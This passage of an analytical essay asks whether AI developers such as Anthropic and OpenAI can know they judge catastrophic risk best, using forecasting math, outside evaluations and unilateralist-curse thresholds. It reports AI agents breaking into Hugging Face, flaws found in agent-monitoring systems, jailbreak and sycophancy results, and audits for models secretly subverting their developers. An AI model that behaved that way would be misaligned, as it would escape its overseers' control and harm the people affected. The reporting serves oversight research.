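Anthropic's index of how much of its AI research Claude leads is harder to check. It stood at 26% in August, but the company acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings. If the models recognise 90% of the work that Claude led and wrongly credit Claude with 10% of everything else, a measured share of 26% would mean a true share of 20%. If they wrongly credit Claude with 20% of everything else, the true share would be only about 9%. A constant error that large would have shown up in February, when the index was below 1%. The rise would be misleading only if the models had become more likely to credit Claude wrongly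 over those six months. People could test this by rating a sample of the same work.

In June, the US Commerce Department overruled Anthropic's judgment and ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Hendrix, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*). Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all its customers. The government thought it had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and the risks were no different from those of models already on the market.

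The order came two days after Amodei called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. He could consistently support that power and object to this use of it, especially since Hendrix also thinks the government was acting without a proper process. Anthropic still trusted its own estimate when an outside authority disagreed, but the episode doesn't show which of them was right.

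Some of developers' judgments have held up under outside review. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, questioned the methodology of one of Anthropic's risk reports but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi. Outsiders are also much more likely to hear about a failed assessment than a sound one, so these cases can't show how often developers are wrong or which developer is wrong most often. Anthropic and OpenAI account for most of the list partly because they have disclosed and discussed their failures, and a company that disclosed nothing would appear to have a better record.

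### Predictions about their own conduct

Developers also make predictions about themselves when they promise to act a certain way. In October 2025 Amodei wrote that there were "risks we will not take, even if they would make money". Four months later, Anthropic dropped its central safety pledge, which was never to train a model without adequate safety guarantees in advance. According to Frontier Voices, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said it no longer made sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Kaplan cited competition, not money, so the two statements don't strictly conflict. But when Anthropic made the pledge, it evidently overestimated how willing it would be to keep it under pressure.

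Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility, according to thezvi. It is still evidence against the race-to-the-top theory, because Kaplan says that rivals' pace led Anthropic to loosen its standards. But other developers have published safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's, as the theory predicts, though Dubach notes in a later version of his essay that shared regulatory pressure could also explain the similarity. In September 2026 Altman and Musk also quickly endorsed Amodei's essay urging developers to pace their most advanced work. Showing that Anthropic caused any of this would require knowing what its rivals would have done without it, which Amodei can't easily learn from experience.

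### How outsiders rank the developers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, asks independent experts to grade developers in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. None scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling systems far more capable than today's.

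The index gives some support to Anthropic's view that it takes more care than most of its rivals, since it scored slightly higher than OpenAI, though both received the same letter grade. But the scores don't support any developer's belief that it has the danger under control. As thezvi writes of Anthropic, a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough.

However, the experts graded policies, disclosures and plans, because outsiders can see them. They did not ask each company for probabilities and compare them with what happened. How well a developer documents its safety work may not reflect how well it judges the risk. The institute's own views may also influence what the index rewards. Ranking first therefore gives a developer little additional reason to believe that its estimate of catastrophic risk is the most precise.

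### Asking for limits and holding back

Some of the developers' statements and actions suggest that they don't fully trust their own judgment. Turan (2026), in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*, reports that Amodei wanted mandatory testing, with the government able to block or reverse a release that fails. In September, OpenAI supported a California law on independent auditors. Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on voluntary safety commitments, including review by an external auditor (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

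A developer that asks for a binding outside check may be accepting that its own judgment could be wrong, or it may think itself the best-informed and expect to pass where its rivals fail. Rules could also protect large companies from smaller competitors, which is how AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* interprets the campaign. It points out that the accord has no deadlines, named auditors or penalties, and asks for less than the companies had publicly demanded. The accord is therefore weaker evidence of humility than Amodei's proposal, which would let someone else stop Anthropic from releasing a model it considered safe.

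Calls for a joint slowdown are similarly ambiguous. Umoh notes in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the limits in Amodei's September essay depend on coordination across the industry. A developer might want everyone to slow down because it doubts its own judgment or everyone else's. OpenAI's discussions with Anthropic and Google DeepMind are slightly better evidence, since a company that thought it had nothing to learn from its rivals would have less reason to spend weeks talking to them about safety. But the companies may have discussed only what pace to agree on, without exchanging estimates.

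A developer gives up more by withholding a model than by making a statement. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In the meantime it offered them only to selected partners working on cyber defence. Amodei estimated that the company had probably given up a significant part of its several-month lead. Alberto argues in *How Anthropic Courted Trump* that the restricted model was also the company's most persuasive tool in lobbying for government oversight. Both accounts could be true, since a delay can be a sacrifice even if it brings the company some influence.

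In November Anthropic went further and postponed the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from that month to January, to strengthen its safeguards, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay, and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress. Altman and Brockman responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

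The delay is notable because Anthropic had seemed unwilling to slow down alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concluded from the prospectus that the company would pace its work only if the whole industry did. He also described its core plan as using AI to build better AI, which the company said it needed to do to keep up with rivals. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, Tech Trenches is sceptical of the delay because nobody outside Anthropic can verify the original date or the new one, and the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. The prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

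Even if the dates are accurate, Anthropic relied on its own assessment both when it held back Mythos and when it postponed the training. In both cases it gave its own safeguards as the reason, not a rival's estimate or restraint. So these decisions show that the company will sometimes act on its own doubts even when doing so sets it back, but not how it would treat another developer's doubts if it had none itself, like the optimist in the opening case.

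### What confident words are worth

*A Status-Enhancement Account of Overconfidence* (Anderson, Brion, Moore and Kennedy, 2012) reports six studies of why people believe they are better than others. Overconfident people gained higher status in their groups, both in brief laboratory tasks and over longer periods, partly because they behaved in ways that made them look competent. People who wanted status more were also more overconfident, including when the researchers had increased that desire. This suggests that executives who compete for status could come to believe their own claims, so their confidence might be sincere even if the status it brings helped produce it.

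Those rewards are large for frontier developers. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to UA.News. A reputation for judgment also attracts staff. The State of AI describes Anthropic's willingness to talk about danger as part of its brand, and reports that the company's safety reputation drew the researcher Jacob Coxon there in 2026. He resigned in September, accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. An AI company can therefore gain status by warning about AI as well as by sounding confident, if it also seems to understand the danger better than others.

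A confident public statement may reveal little about what an executive believes. Suppose half of all executives privately think their company judges the risk best. If 90% of that half sound confident in public, and 70% of the other half do too because it benefits them, then hearing an executive sound confident should raise the chance that they hold the belief only from 50% to about 56%. Hearing an executive express doubt is more informative, because it lowers the chance to 25%.

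Admissions need the same scrutiny, because some are easier to make than others. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings*, Amodei wrote in August that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world. That is a frank admission about results, but it doesn't address how well the company judges risk. Saini and Wang's *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* reports that Altman called even a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable". His remark is about how much risk he would tolerate, not whether he can tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance.

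Documents that weren't written for the public might be more revealing, although their writers had purposes too. Altman sent his 2015 email while trying to interest Musk in a joint project. Legal liability discourages companies from making false claims in a prospectus, but it also encourages them to list every possible danger so that investors can't complain later. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes about 94 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus, including a warning that its models may take harmful actions on their own. Even so, thezvi thought the company had played down the danger considerably to sound more like a normal business.

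Employees could provide better evidence than executives, because they see how their company reaches its estimates and many have worked for a rival. There seems to be no published survey in which staff at AI companies rank their employer's judgment against its competitors'. The available evidence is anecdotal. Axios reported widespread concern among employees at Anthropic and OpenAI that internal models were advancing too fast to release safely or to keep improving. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, publicly called him "correct". Neither example shows whether these employees trust another company's judgment more, and they may think that every developer, including their own, is overconfident.

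## How a developer could test its own precision

A developer testing whether it is the best-informed should start from the chance a stranger would give it. A stranger who knew only that there were five developers would give each a 1 in 5 chance of having the most precise estimate of a given risk. The developer can then ask how far each piece of evidence should move that figure.

A developer's feeling that it is the best-informed should barely change its estimate of the chance that it is. Suppose, for illustration, that the best-informed developer would feel this way 95% of the time and each of the others 70% of the time. Across 100 groups of five developers, 95 developers would feel this way and be right, while 280 would feel this way and be wrong. A developer with the feeling should therefore raise its estimate only from 20% to about 25%. Even if the best-informed developer always felt this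 way and the others did so only half the time, the estimate should rise to just 33%.

Evidence counts for much more if a worse-informed developer would be unlikely to have it. If 60% of best-informed developers had a certain kind of track record, but only 10% of the others did, a developer with that record could raise its estimated chance of being the best informed from 20% to 60%. To get from 20% to even odds, it would need evidence that the best-informed developer is four times as likely to have as any other developer. A large safety team or a long published safety policy probably falls well short of this, because a developer can have either without judging risk well.

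### Scoring forecasts

The most direct test is to write forecasts down and score them. Before anyone knows the answer, staff give a probability or a number, a date, and a rule for settling the question. They might forecast whether outside testers will break a new safeguard within 30 days, or what share of a set of tasks the next model will complete. Someone outside the team keeps the record so nobody can quietly drop bad forecasts. Rival developers have to answer the same questions, or the one with the easiest questions would get the best score.

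Suppose Anna's company says there is a 40% chance that testers will break the safeguard, Ben's says 70%, and the testers do break it. Anna's company gets a Brier score of (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36 and Ben's gets (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. Lower is better, so Ben's company wins. But if the true chance was 40%, Anna's company's forecast was exactly right. Over many such questions, Anna's company would average 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24, while Ben's would average 0.33. On any single question, Ben's company still has a 40% chance of getting the better score.

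This kind of luck can take many questions to even out. If Ben's company is always 30 points too high, a standard two-sided test at the 5% level would need about 84 shared questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it is only 10 points too high, the test would need about 750.

Forecasts of quantities are more informative because they show the size of each error, which is what precision measures. Suppose two developers' errors are normally distributed around zero, and one has an error variance 1.5 times as large as the other's, so that it is two thirds as precise. The number of questions each must answer is about

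n ≈ 1 + 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 1.5)² ≈ 190

The 1.96 is the cut-off for the 5% test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The 4 is there because the logarithm of each of the two estimated variances has a sampling variance of about 2/(n − 1). If one variance were double the other, about 66 questions would be enough. A developer that wants to compare itself with four rivals, and to guard against beating one of them by chance, needs about 270 questions.

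The questions also have to be independent, which is hard to achieve. If the 190 questions come in groups of ten, each about one model, and the errors within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the full set provides only as much information as about 58 independent questions.

The speed of AI research inside Anthropic became a partial test of this kind in 2026. Using the company's internal data, the evaluator METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the company had given a figure of 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's was higher because it included unreleased models. So Anthropic's figure held up quite well. Outsiders' forecasts had been less accurate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential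 RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Having the data evidently helped Anthropic with this question, though METR's estimate is an imperfect standard for comparison. METR warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement. Being close to the work didn't always help. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the company's best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. They were describing their own work, not the company's progress, and METR considered the polls very weak evidence. But an impression like that could easily influence a company's view of the risk.

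A developer that excels at short-term questions may be only ordinary at judging catastrophic risk. Questions that settle within months mostly concern things that happen often and leave data behind, whereas a catastrophe might depend on an ability that no earlier model had. Suppose that the developer with the best judgment of catastrophic risk has a 40% chance of also winning the short-term contest, and that each of the other four has a 15% chance. The winner should then put its chance of being the best judge of catastrophic risk at 40%. That is twice the 20% it started with but still below 50%, and it assumes that the contest had enough questions to identify the real winner.

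### Asking the rivals

A developer could also ask its rivals to assess its judgment. Herodotus reports in his *Histories* (8.123) that after the Greeks defeated the Persian fleet at Salamis in 480 BC, their commanders voted on who deserved first and second prize for service in the war. Each commander put himself first, but most put Themistocles of Athens second. The second-place votes were more informative because the commanders were judging someone else, as a developer's rivals would be.

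Five developers could hold the same vote on who judges catastrophic risk best and ignore each developer's vote for itself. Suppose B, C and D each put A second, behind themselves, while A and E put B second. A then has three of the four votes it could have received, and B has two. A's lead could be due to chance, because if all five had voted at random, some developer would have received at least three votes about 25% of the time. Only a unanimous result would be hard to explain by chance, since random voting would produce one about 2% of the time.

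Developers also have reasons to vote dishonestly. If customers or regulators might hear the result, a company could rank its weakest competitor second to deny the vote to its strongest. A secret ballot would spare voters embarrassment but wouldn't remove this incentive. Asking employees who have worked for two or more of the companies might help, because they have heard internal discussions at each, though some will hold shares in one company or a grudge against another.

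Honest votes can be misleading too. Suppose A, B, C and D all rely on the same flawed test, and E has discovered the flaw. E's estimates will look odd to the other four, so it may get no votes even though it is the best-informed. Developers also can't judge reasoning they haven't seen, so they might just reward the company that publishes the most thorough reports. And votes only rank the developers, so A could win every vote while being hardly more precise than B.

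### Swapping tests

Rivals can provide better evidence by testing one another's models. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. They relaxed some external safety filters for the tests and published the results in August.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. In the largest part, one version of Claude drew each model into long simulated conversations, and another version scored the transcripts, usually without being told which model had been tested. Overall, OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better. The general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, helped more readily with harmful requests, such as planning an attack on a sporting event. Every model except o3 flattered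 users or agreed with them too much.

OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were very good at following an operator's instructions when a user tried to override them, slightly better than o3. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions meant to provoke factual errors, and the answers they did give were often wrong.

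The results also depended partly on how the tests were designed and graded. Anthropic had built its set-up for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with its unfamiliar way of calling tools in about 6% of transcripts. OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions was tilted in its competitor's favor. Human testers had developed the prompts by attacking particular models, and OpenAI reused them on Claude, which may have had different weaknesses. In one jailbreak scenario, Claude seemed to do worse than o3 until OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader.

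The most believable results are therefore those that go against the tilt, such as o3's good behaviour in a set-up built for Claude. But o3 did no better than the Claude 4 models when Anthropic used a different automated auditor, which tried many short conversations. Each company would have understood the two sets of models less accurately if it had relied on one test of its own.

Bowman and colleagues wrote that testing OpenAI's models had helped them find many ways to improve Anthropic's tests. OpenAI valued some of the stranger scenarios, but thought it was generally already working on the problems Anthropic had found. A developer with excellent judgment would say this, but so might one that had been surprised by the findings and forgotten its surprise, as people often do once they know how something turned out.

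Sealed predictions could separate the two. Before the next exchange, each company could write down how often it expects the other to catch its models misbehaving on each kind of test. If Anna's company predicts 2% and Ben's finds 10%, the difference measures how far her company misjudged its own model on a test it did not choose. Each company could also predict the other model's results, which would show whether it understands its rival as well as it thinks.

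Averaging the two companies' results would give each a more precise estimate. The developer whose 10,000 tests all shared a flaw ended with a precision of about 1. If a rival's tests have an equally large but unrelated flaw, the average of their results has a precision of about 2. The gain is smaller if the flaws are related, which seems likely for companies that read the same research and hire from the same pool.

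The 2025 exchange also covered only publicly available models, but by late 2026 some of the most worrying behaviour involved unreleased ones. A developer would have to trust a competitor a great deal to let it test those. Bowman and colleagues expected such exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take so much organising. They thought that publishing tests for anyone to run would be easier to expand, though developers can tune their models to a published test.

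### Letting outsiders in

Outside evaluators can examine a developer's unreleased models without competing for its customers. They can also check whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusions, even when those conclusions are correct. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the report's evidence did not support it. The argument drew on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report's evidence, but it was persuaded by later evidence, including the results of its own tests.

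If reviewers had scored only the conclusion, Anthropic would have received full marks. A developer that reaches the right answer for poor reasons is likely to be wrong more often in future, and a reviewer can notice the poor reasoning before a disaster happens. Reviewers can also improve the estimate. When METR examined Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it read unredacted drafts and asked for more evidence, and both the report and the review went through several revisions.

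An evaluator that works with several developers could compare them, which no developer can do from the inside. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR test internal models for its Frontier Risk Report in 2026. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their confidential evidence METR could publish, but they had no editorial control. The report covered the danger from AI agents inside the companies and was not meant to rank anyone's judgment. But an evaluator in that position could ask all four companies the same questions before testing their models, then score the answers.

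Outsiders' discoveries can help a developer estimate roughly how many flaws it is missing. Suppose a developer knows of 40 flaws in its monitoring system, and an outside team working independently finds 30, of which the developer already knew 20. Since the developer knew of two thirds of the flaws the outsiders found, it has probably found about two thirds of all the flaws. That would put the total at about 60, including about ten that neither team has found. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. The method underestimates the total if both teams tend to look in the same places.

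In July and August 2026, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent a researcher into OpenAI to look for weaknesses in its system for monitoring AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new ones. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified this. The public saw only a broad summary of their 61-page report, so outsiders can't work out what share of the flaws OpenAI had missed.

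### What the September pledges have produced

In September 2026, Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with the kind of access its employees have, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By December, the two companies had kept these promises to different degrees.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. The two companies already ran a joint business group, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had published an open letter opposing such ties. In October Anthropic brought in six researchers from METR, which doesn't accept payment for its evaluations. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that they received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment staff. Anthropic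 gave up the right to block what they publish. It can ask them to remove some information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, but they can say publicly whether they think a removal was justified.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people at the company for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) for bad behaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. Transluce has six weeks to examine how good those tests are. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes these projects but concludes that the access is nothing like an employee's, and that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

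Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

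These limits matter for a test of judgment because an evaluator who can talk only to people the company has approved will hear mostly about problems the company already recognises. Employees also have to feel free to speak. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this.

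None of the evaluators embedded under the September pledges seems to have published any findings by December. The most substantial result from deep access was METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research, which came from an arrangement that predates those pledges. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also compared its findings with Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration" at the time. METR had also read a private version of the risk report, so the understatement may reflect what Anthropic chose to publish rather than what it knew.

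Readers can't settle this for themselves, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removals in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, but the removals still mean that the public has to take METR's word for much of the report, and METR admits that its view of what might slow progress changed several times during the work.

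Evaluators can be overstretched, too. Three researchers investigated OpenAI's agents after the agents broke into Hugging Face. The researchers had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to other AI agents. Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the reports from these other agents were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

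### Writing the argument down first

Outsiders can check a developer's judgment more easily if the developer has committed to an argument in advance. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. According to The Free Press Journal, Altman said in September that OpenAI now writes safety cases before any major reinforcement learning run it expects to make a model much more capable. He said older safety policies had concentrated on the release of finished models, not on what happens during development.

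Breaking an argument into claims makes it easier to see where it could fail. Apollo plans to assess four claims at OpenAI: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. If a safety case needs four claims to be true, and each is independently 90% likely, there is about a 66% chance that all four are. A team that finds each claim convincing on its own can easily miss this. The 66% figure is too low if some of the claims are backups for others, so a good safety case should make clear which ones are essential.

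The developer can also put a probability on each claim and have someone score those probabilities later. If it was 95% sure that no model had attempted subversion internally, and an evaluator finds an attempt in the logs, its Brier score for that claim is about 0.90, close to the worst possible. The main weakness is that the developer chooses the claims. It won't include a claim about a danger it hasn't thought of, and its safety case may look complete to anyone who hasn't thought of that danger either.

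### Arguing the opposite case

Developers can also try to improve how their staff think. Psychologists have tested several techniques for this and found real but fairly small benefits.

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked people to choose between two answers to general knowledge questions and say how sure they were. People who had to write down a reason why their answer might be wrong became better calibrated. Writing down a reason in favour of their answer made no difference, presumably because they had already thought of some. A developer that asks its staff to justify a release may therefore gain very little unless it also asks them to argue against it.

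People can also get a second opinion from themselves. Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked people factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then had them guess again. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either. A second guess made immediately helped about a tenth as much as someone else's guess would have, and one made three weeks later helped about a third as much. Suppose an equally good and independent rival's estimate would raise a developer's precision from 1 to 2. If the developer's own second estimate reduced variance by a third as much, it would raise precision only to 1.2.

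Training also helps. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on four years of forecasting tournaments. Forecasters who took a course of less than an hour had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than those who did not. An improvement of that size would lower a score of 0.30 to between about 0.27 and 0.28. The course's advice included starting from how often similar events had happened and averaging several estimates. The questions were about world politics and had answers within months, so the forecasters could practise in a way that people judging catastrophes cannot.

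*The End of Overconfidence*, Krueger and Heck's review of a book by Don Moore, describes other techniques, such as the premortem, in which people imagine that a plan has already failed and try to explain why. Moore also found that people who learned to spread their probabilities over a range of outcomes became less overprecise. But overplacement is harder to correct, because the right adjustment depends on the task. People should raise their opinion of others on easy tasks and lower it on hard ones. A developer that can't tell whether judging catastrophic risk feels easy or hard to its staff won't know which way to adjust.

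A developer could become more precise through all these habits and still not know how it ranks. If all five developers took the same course and improved by 10%, their order would stay the same. The habits could even make a developer more convinced that it is the best-informed, if it knows about its own premortems but not about anyone else's.

### Marking one's own test

A developer that runs these tests itself has to use the judgment it is testing to choose the questions, pick the evaluators and interpret the results. The weakest students in Kruger and Dunning's grammar study saw tests on which other students had done better, and still didn't lower their opinion of themselves.

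However, those students had no answer key. A developer that is poor at judging risk can still subtract a forecast from an outcome, just as someone who can't solve a logic problem can still count how many answers match a key. It can also leave many of the other decisions to outsiders. Rivals could write half of the questions, and an outside body could choose the scoring rule and keep the sealed forecasts. The developer could also say beforehand which results would change its mind. For example, it might commit to treating its judgment as no better than average if it isn't among the top two after 200 questions. Without such a commitment, a developer that does badly can decide afterward that the questions were the wrong ones.

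Nobody can check estimates of catastrophic risk against known answers, though, so someone must still judge whether a good record on ordinary questions is evidence of accuracy on these, and how strong that evidence is. If the developer leaves this to outsiders, it has to decide which outsiders are competent. That is easier than estimating the risk, and the developer can consult people who disagree with it and with one another, but it can't completely avoid relying on its own judgment.

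Evidence that a developer is wrong about its own abilities is easier to interpret than evidence that it is right. If an outsider shows a developer one attack that its monitoring missed, the developer has to stop believing that its monitoring misses nothing. To establish that it judges risk better than its rivals, it may have to answer hundreds of questions and argue that they are relevant.

Even very good results should leave a developer with some doubt. Suppose it wins the short-term forecasting contest, which raises its chance of being the best-informed from 20% to 40%, and also gets at least three of its rivals' second-place votes. If the best-informed developer would do that well in the vote 40% of the time and any other developer 20%, and the two results are independent, its chance rises to about 57%. The developer can check whether it is reading the evidence fairly by imagining that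 a rival had produced the same results. If it would not give that rival a 57% chance of being the best-informed, it should not claim 57% for itself. Across many such cases, the five developers' chances still have to average 20%.

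## What follows if every developer overrates its precision

A developer that never tests its judgment may go on thinking its estimates are the most precise, and so may its four rivals. How much harm this does depends on which safeguards it weakens. Overrating its own precision can undermine four safeguards against a developer's errors: demanding stronger evidence before it acts, remembering how similar steps usually turn out, listening to its rivals, and leaving the decision to whoever judges best.

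### Demanding more before acting alone

When companies bid for an oil field, each estimates how much oil the field holds, and the company with the highest estimate usually wins. That estimate is probably too high, so a company that bids what it thinks the field is worth tends to lose money when it wins. Economists call this the winner's curse. Careful bidders avoid it by bidding less than they think the field is worth, which is called shading.

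Bostrom and colleagues describe an equivalent for people who can each take a step alone. One person's choice matters only if everyone else holds back, and their restraint suggests that they estimated the step's value to be lower. The person should therefore act only if their own estimate of that value is well above zero.

The best threshold for acting depends on the number of agents. In the paper's example, the value of steps like this one follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, and each agent's estimate contains an independent error of the same typical size. The agents can't communicate, and each acts only if its estimate exceeds a threshold they all share. The best threshold is zero for a lone agent, 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. The same calculation gives about 1.13 for five.

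The 0.54 is the estimate at which a developer with one rival breaks even. Real differences between steps are as large as the errors, so the developer should expect half of that estimate to be error and put the step's value at 0.27. But its choice matters only if its rival's estimate was below 0.54, and accounting for that lowers the expected value to zero. With three rivals holding back, the developer would need an estimate of 1 to break even.

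If all five developers use the 1.13 threshold, the chance that at least one takes a step worth −1 falls from 58% in the opening case to about 8%. But they also miss a step worth +1 about 5% of the time, which they would otherwise almost never do.

A developer whose rivals don't shade their estimates has to be much more careful. If the other four would act on any positive estimate and all of them hold back, all four estimates were negative. The developer would need an estimate of about 3.3 to outweigh them.

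These thresholds assume that every agent's estimate is equally precise. A developer that thinks its rivals' estimates are nearly worthless learns almost nothing from their restraint, so it will see little reason to raise its threshold above zero.

### Forgetting how such steps usually turn out

A developer that overrates its precision can also give too little weight to its prior. Suppose most steps of a certain kind have been harmful, with values averaging −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The developers' errors also have a standard deviation of 1. To keep this example separate from shading, assume each developer considers only its prior and its own estimate.

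The two deserve equal weight, so a developer should act only if its estimate is above +1. If the step is really worth −1, each developer has about a 2.3% chance of getting such an estimate, and the chance that at least one of the five acts is about 11%.

Now suppose each developer thinks its error variance is 1/4, and so overestimates its precision by a factor of four. It gives its own estimate four times the weight of the prior and acts on any estimate above +0.25. Each developer acts about 10.6% of the time, and the chance that at least one does is about 43%. In this example the threshold equals the error variance the developer thinks it has, so a developer certain of its estimate would act on any estimate above zero.

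This mistake is overprecision, and a developer can make it without comparing itself to anyone. Overprecision doesn't always make a developer reckless. If the prior averages zero, it changes how good or bad the developer thinks the step is, but not whether the developer thinks it is good or bad, so the decision stays the same. If the prior averages +1, overprecision makes the developer more cautious. The developer should act on any estimate above −1, but it acts only on estimates above −0.25. It therefore takes a step worth −1 about 23% of the time, while a developer that used its prior correctly would take it half the time.

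The danger of overprecision here therefore depends on whether steps of this kind are usually harmful, and developers disagree about that. A developer that has released many models without a disaster may start from a favourable prior, which would then be a bigger problem than its overprecision.

### Outweighing four rivals

Suppose a developer knows its rivals' estimates. Its own is +1.5, and its four rivals, who are equally good judges, average −1. If it gives all five estimates the same weight, it gets an average of −0.5 and holds back. If it thinks it is r times as precise as each rival, its weighted average is

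(1.5r − 4) / (r + 4)

This is positive if r is greater than 8/3, so the developer will go ahead if it thinks its typical error is less than about three fifths the size of a rival's. Many people could believe that about themselves without seeming especially vain. The optimist in the opening case, whose estimate was only +0.3, would have needed to believe its error was much smaller than that relative to a rival's.

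Moderate overrating thus matters mainly in the uncommon case where a developer's estimate is far from everyone else's. The table below shows how often at least one of five equally good developers takes a step worth −1 if they all see one another's estimates.

| How precise each developer thinks it is, compared with each rival | Chance that at least one acts |
|---|---|
| Equally precise | 1.3% |
| 8/3 times as precise | 6% |
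| Five times as precise | 17% |
| So precise that it ignores its rivals | 58% |

Sharing estimates removes most of the danger even if every developer thinks it is five times as precise as the others. The benefit depends on honest estimates and independent errors.

### Letting the best-informed decide

The developers might agree to let the best-informed among them decide. If one were twice as precise as the rest, and everyone knew which, the chance of wrongly taking a step worth −1 would fall to about 8%. But if five equally good developers each nominate themselves, the rule restrains none of them and the chance returns to 58%. Even if three defer and only two nominate themselves, the chance is 29%.

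Bostrom and colleagues suggest, half seriously, that the tallest person able to take the step should decide. Choosing one of five equally good judges this way would reduce the chance of a mistake to 16%. Height has nothing to do with judgment, but people can measure it and agree on the result. They acknowledge that the tallest person may be biased and that few people would accept the rule.

A majority vote would do better, because three of the five developers would have to be wrong in the same direction, which happens about 3% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues call this kind of rule "comply in action, defy in thought", because people follow the group's decision without having to change their minds.

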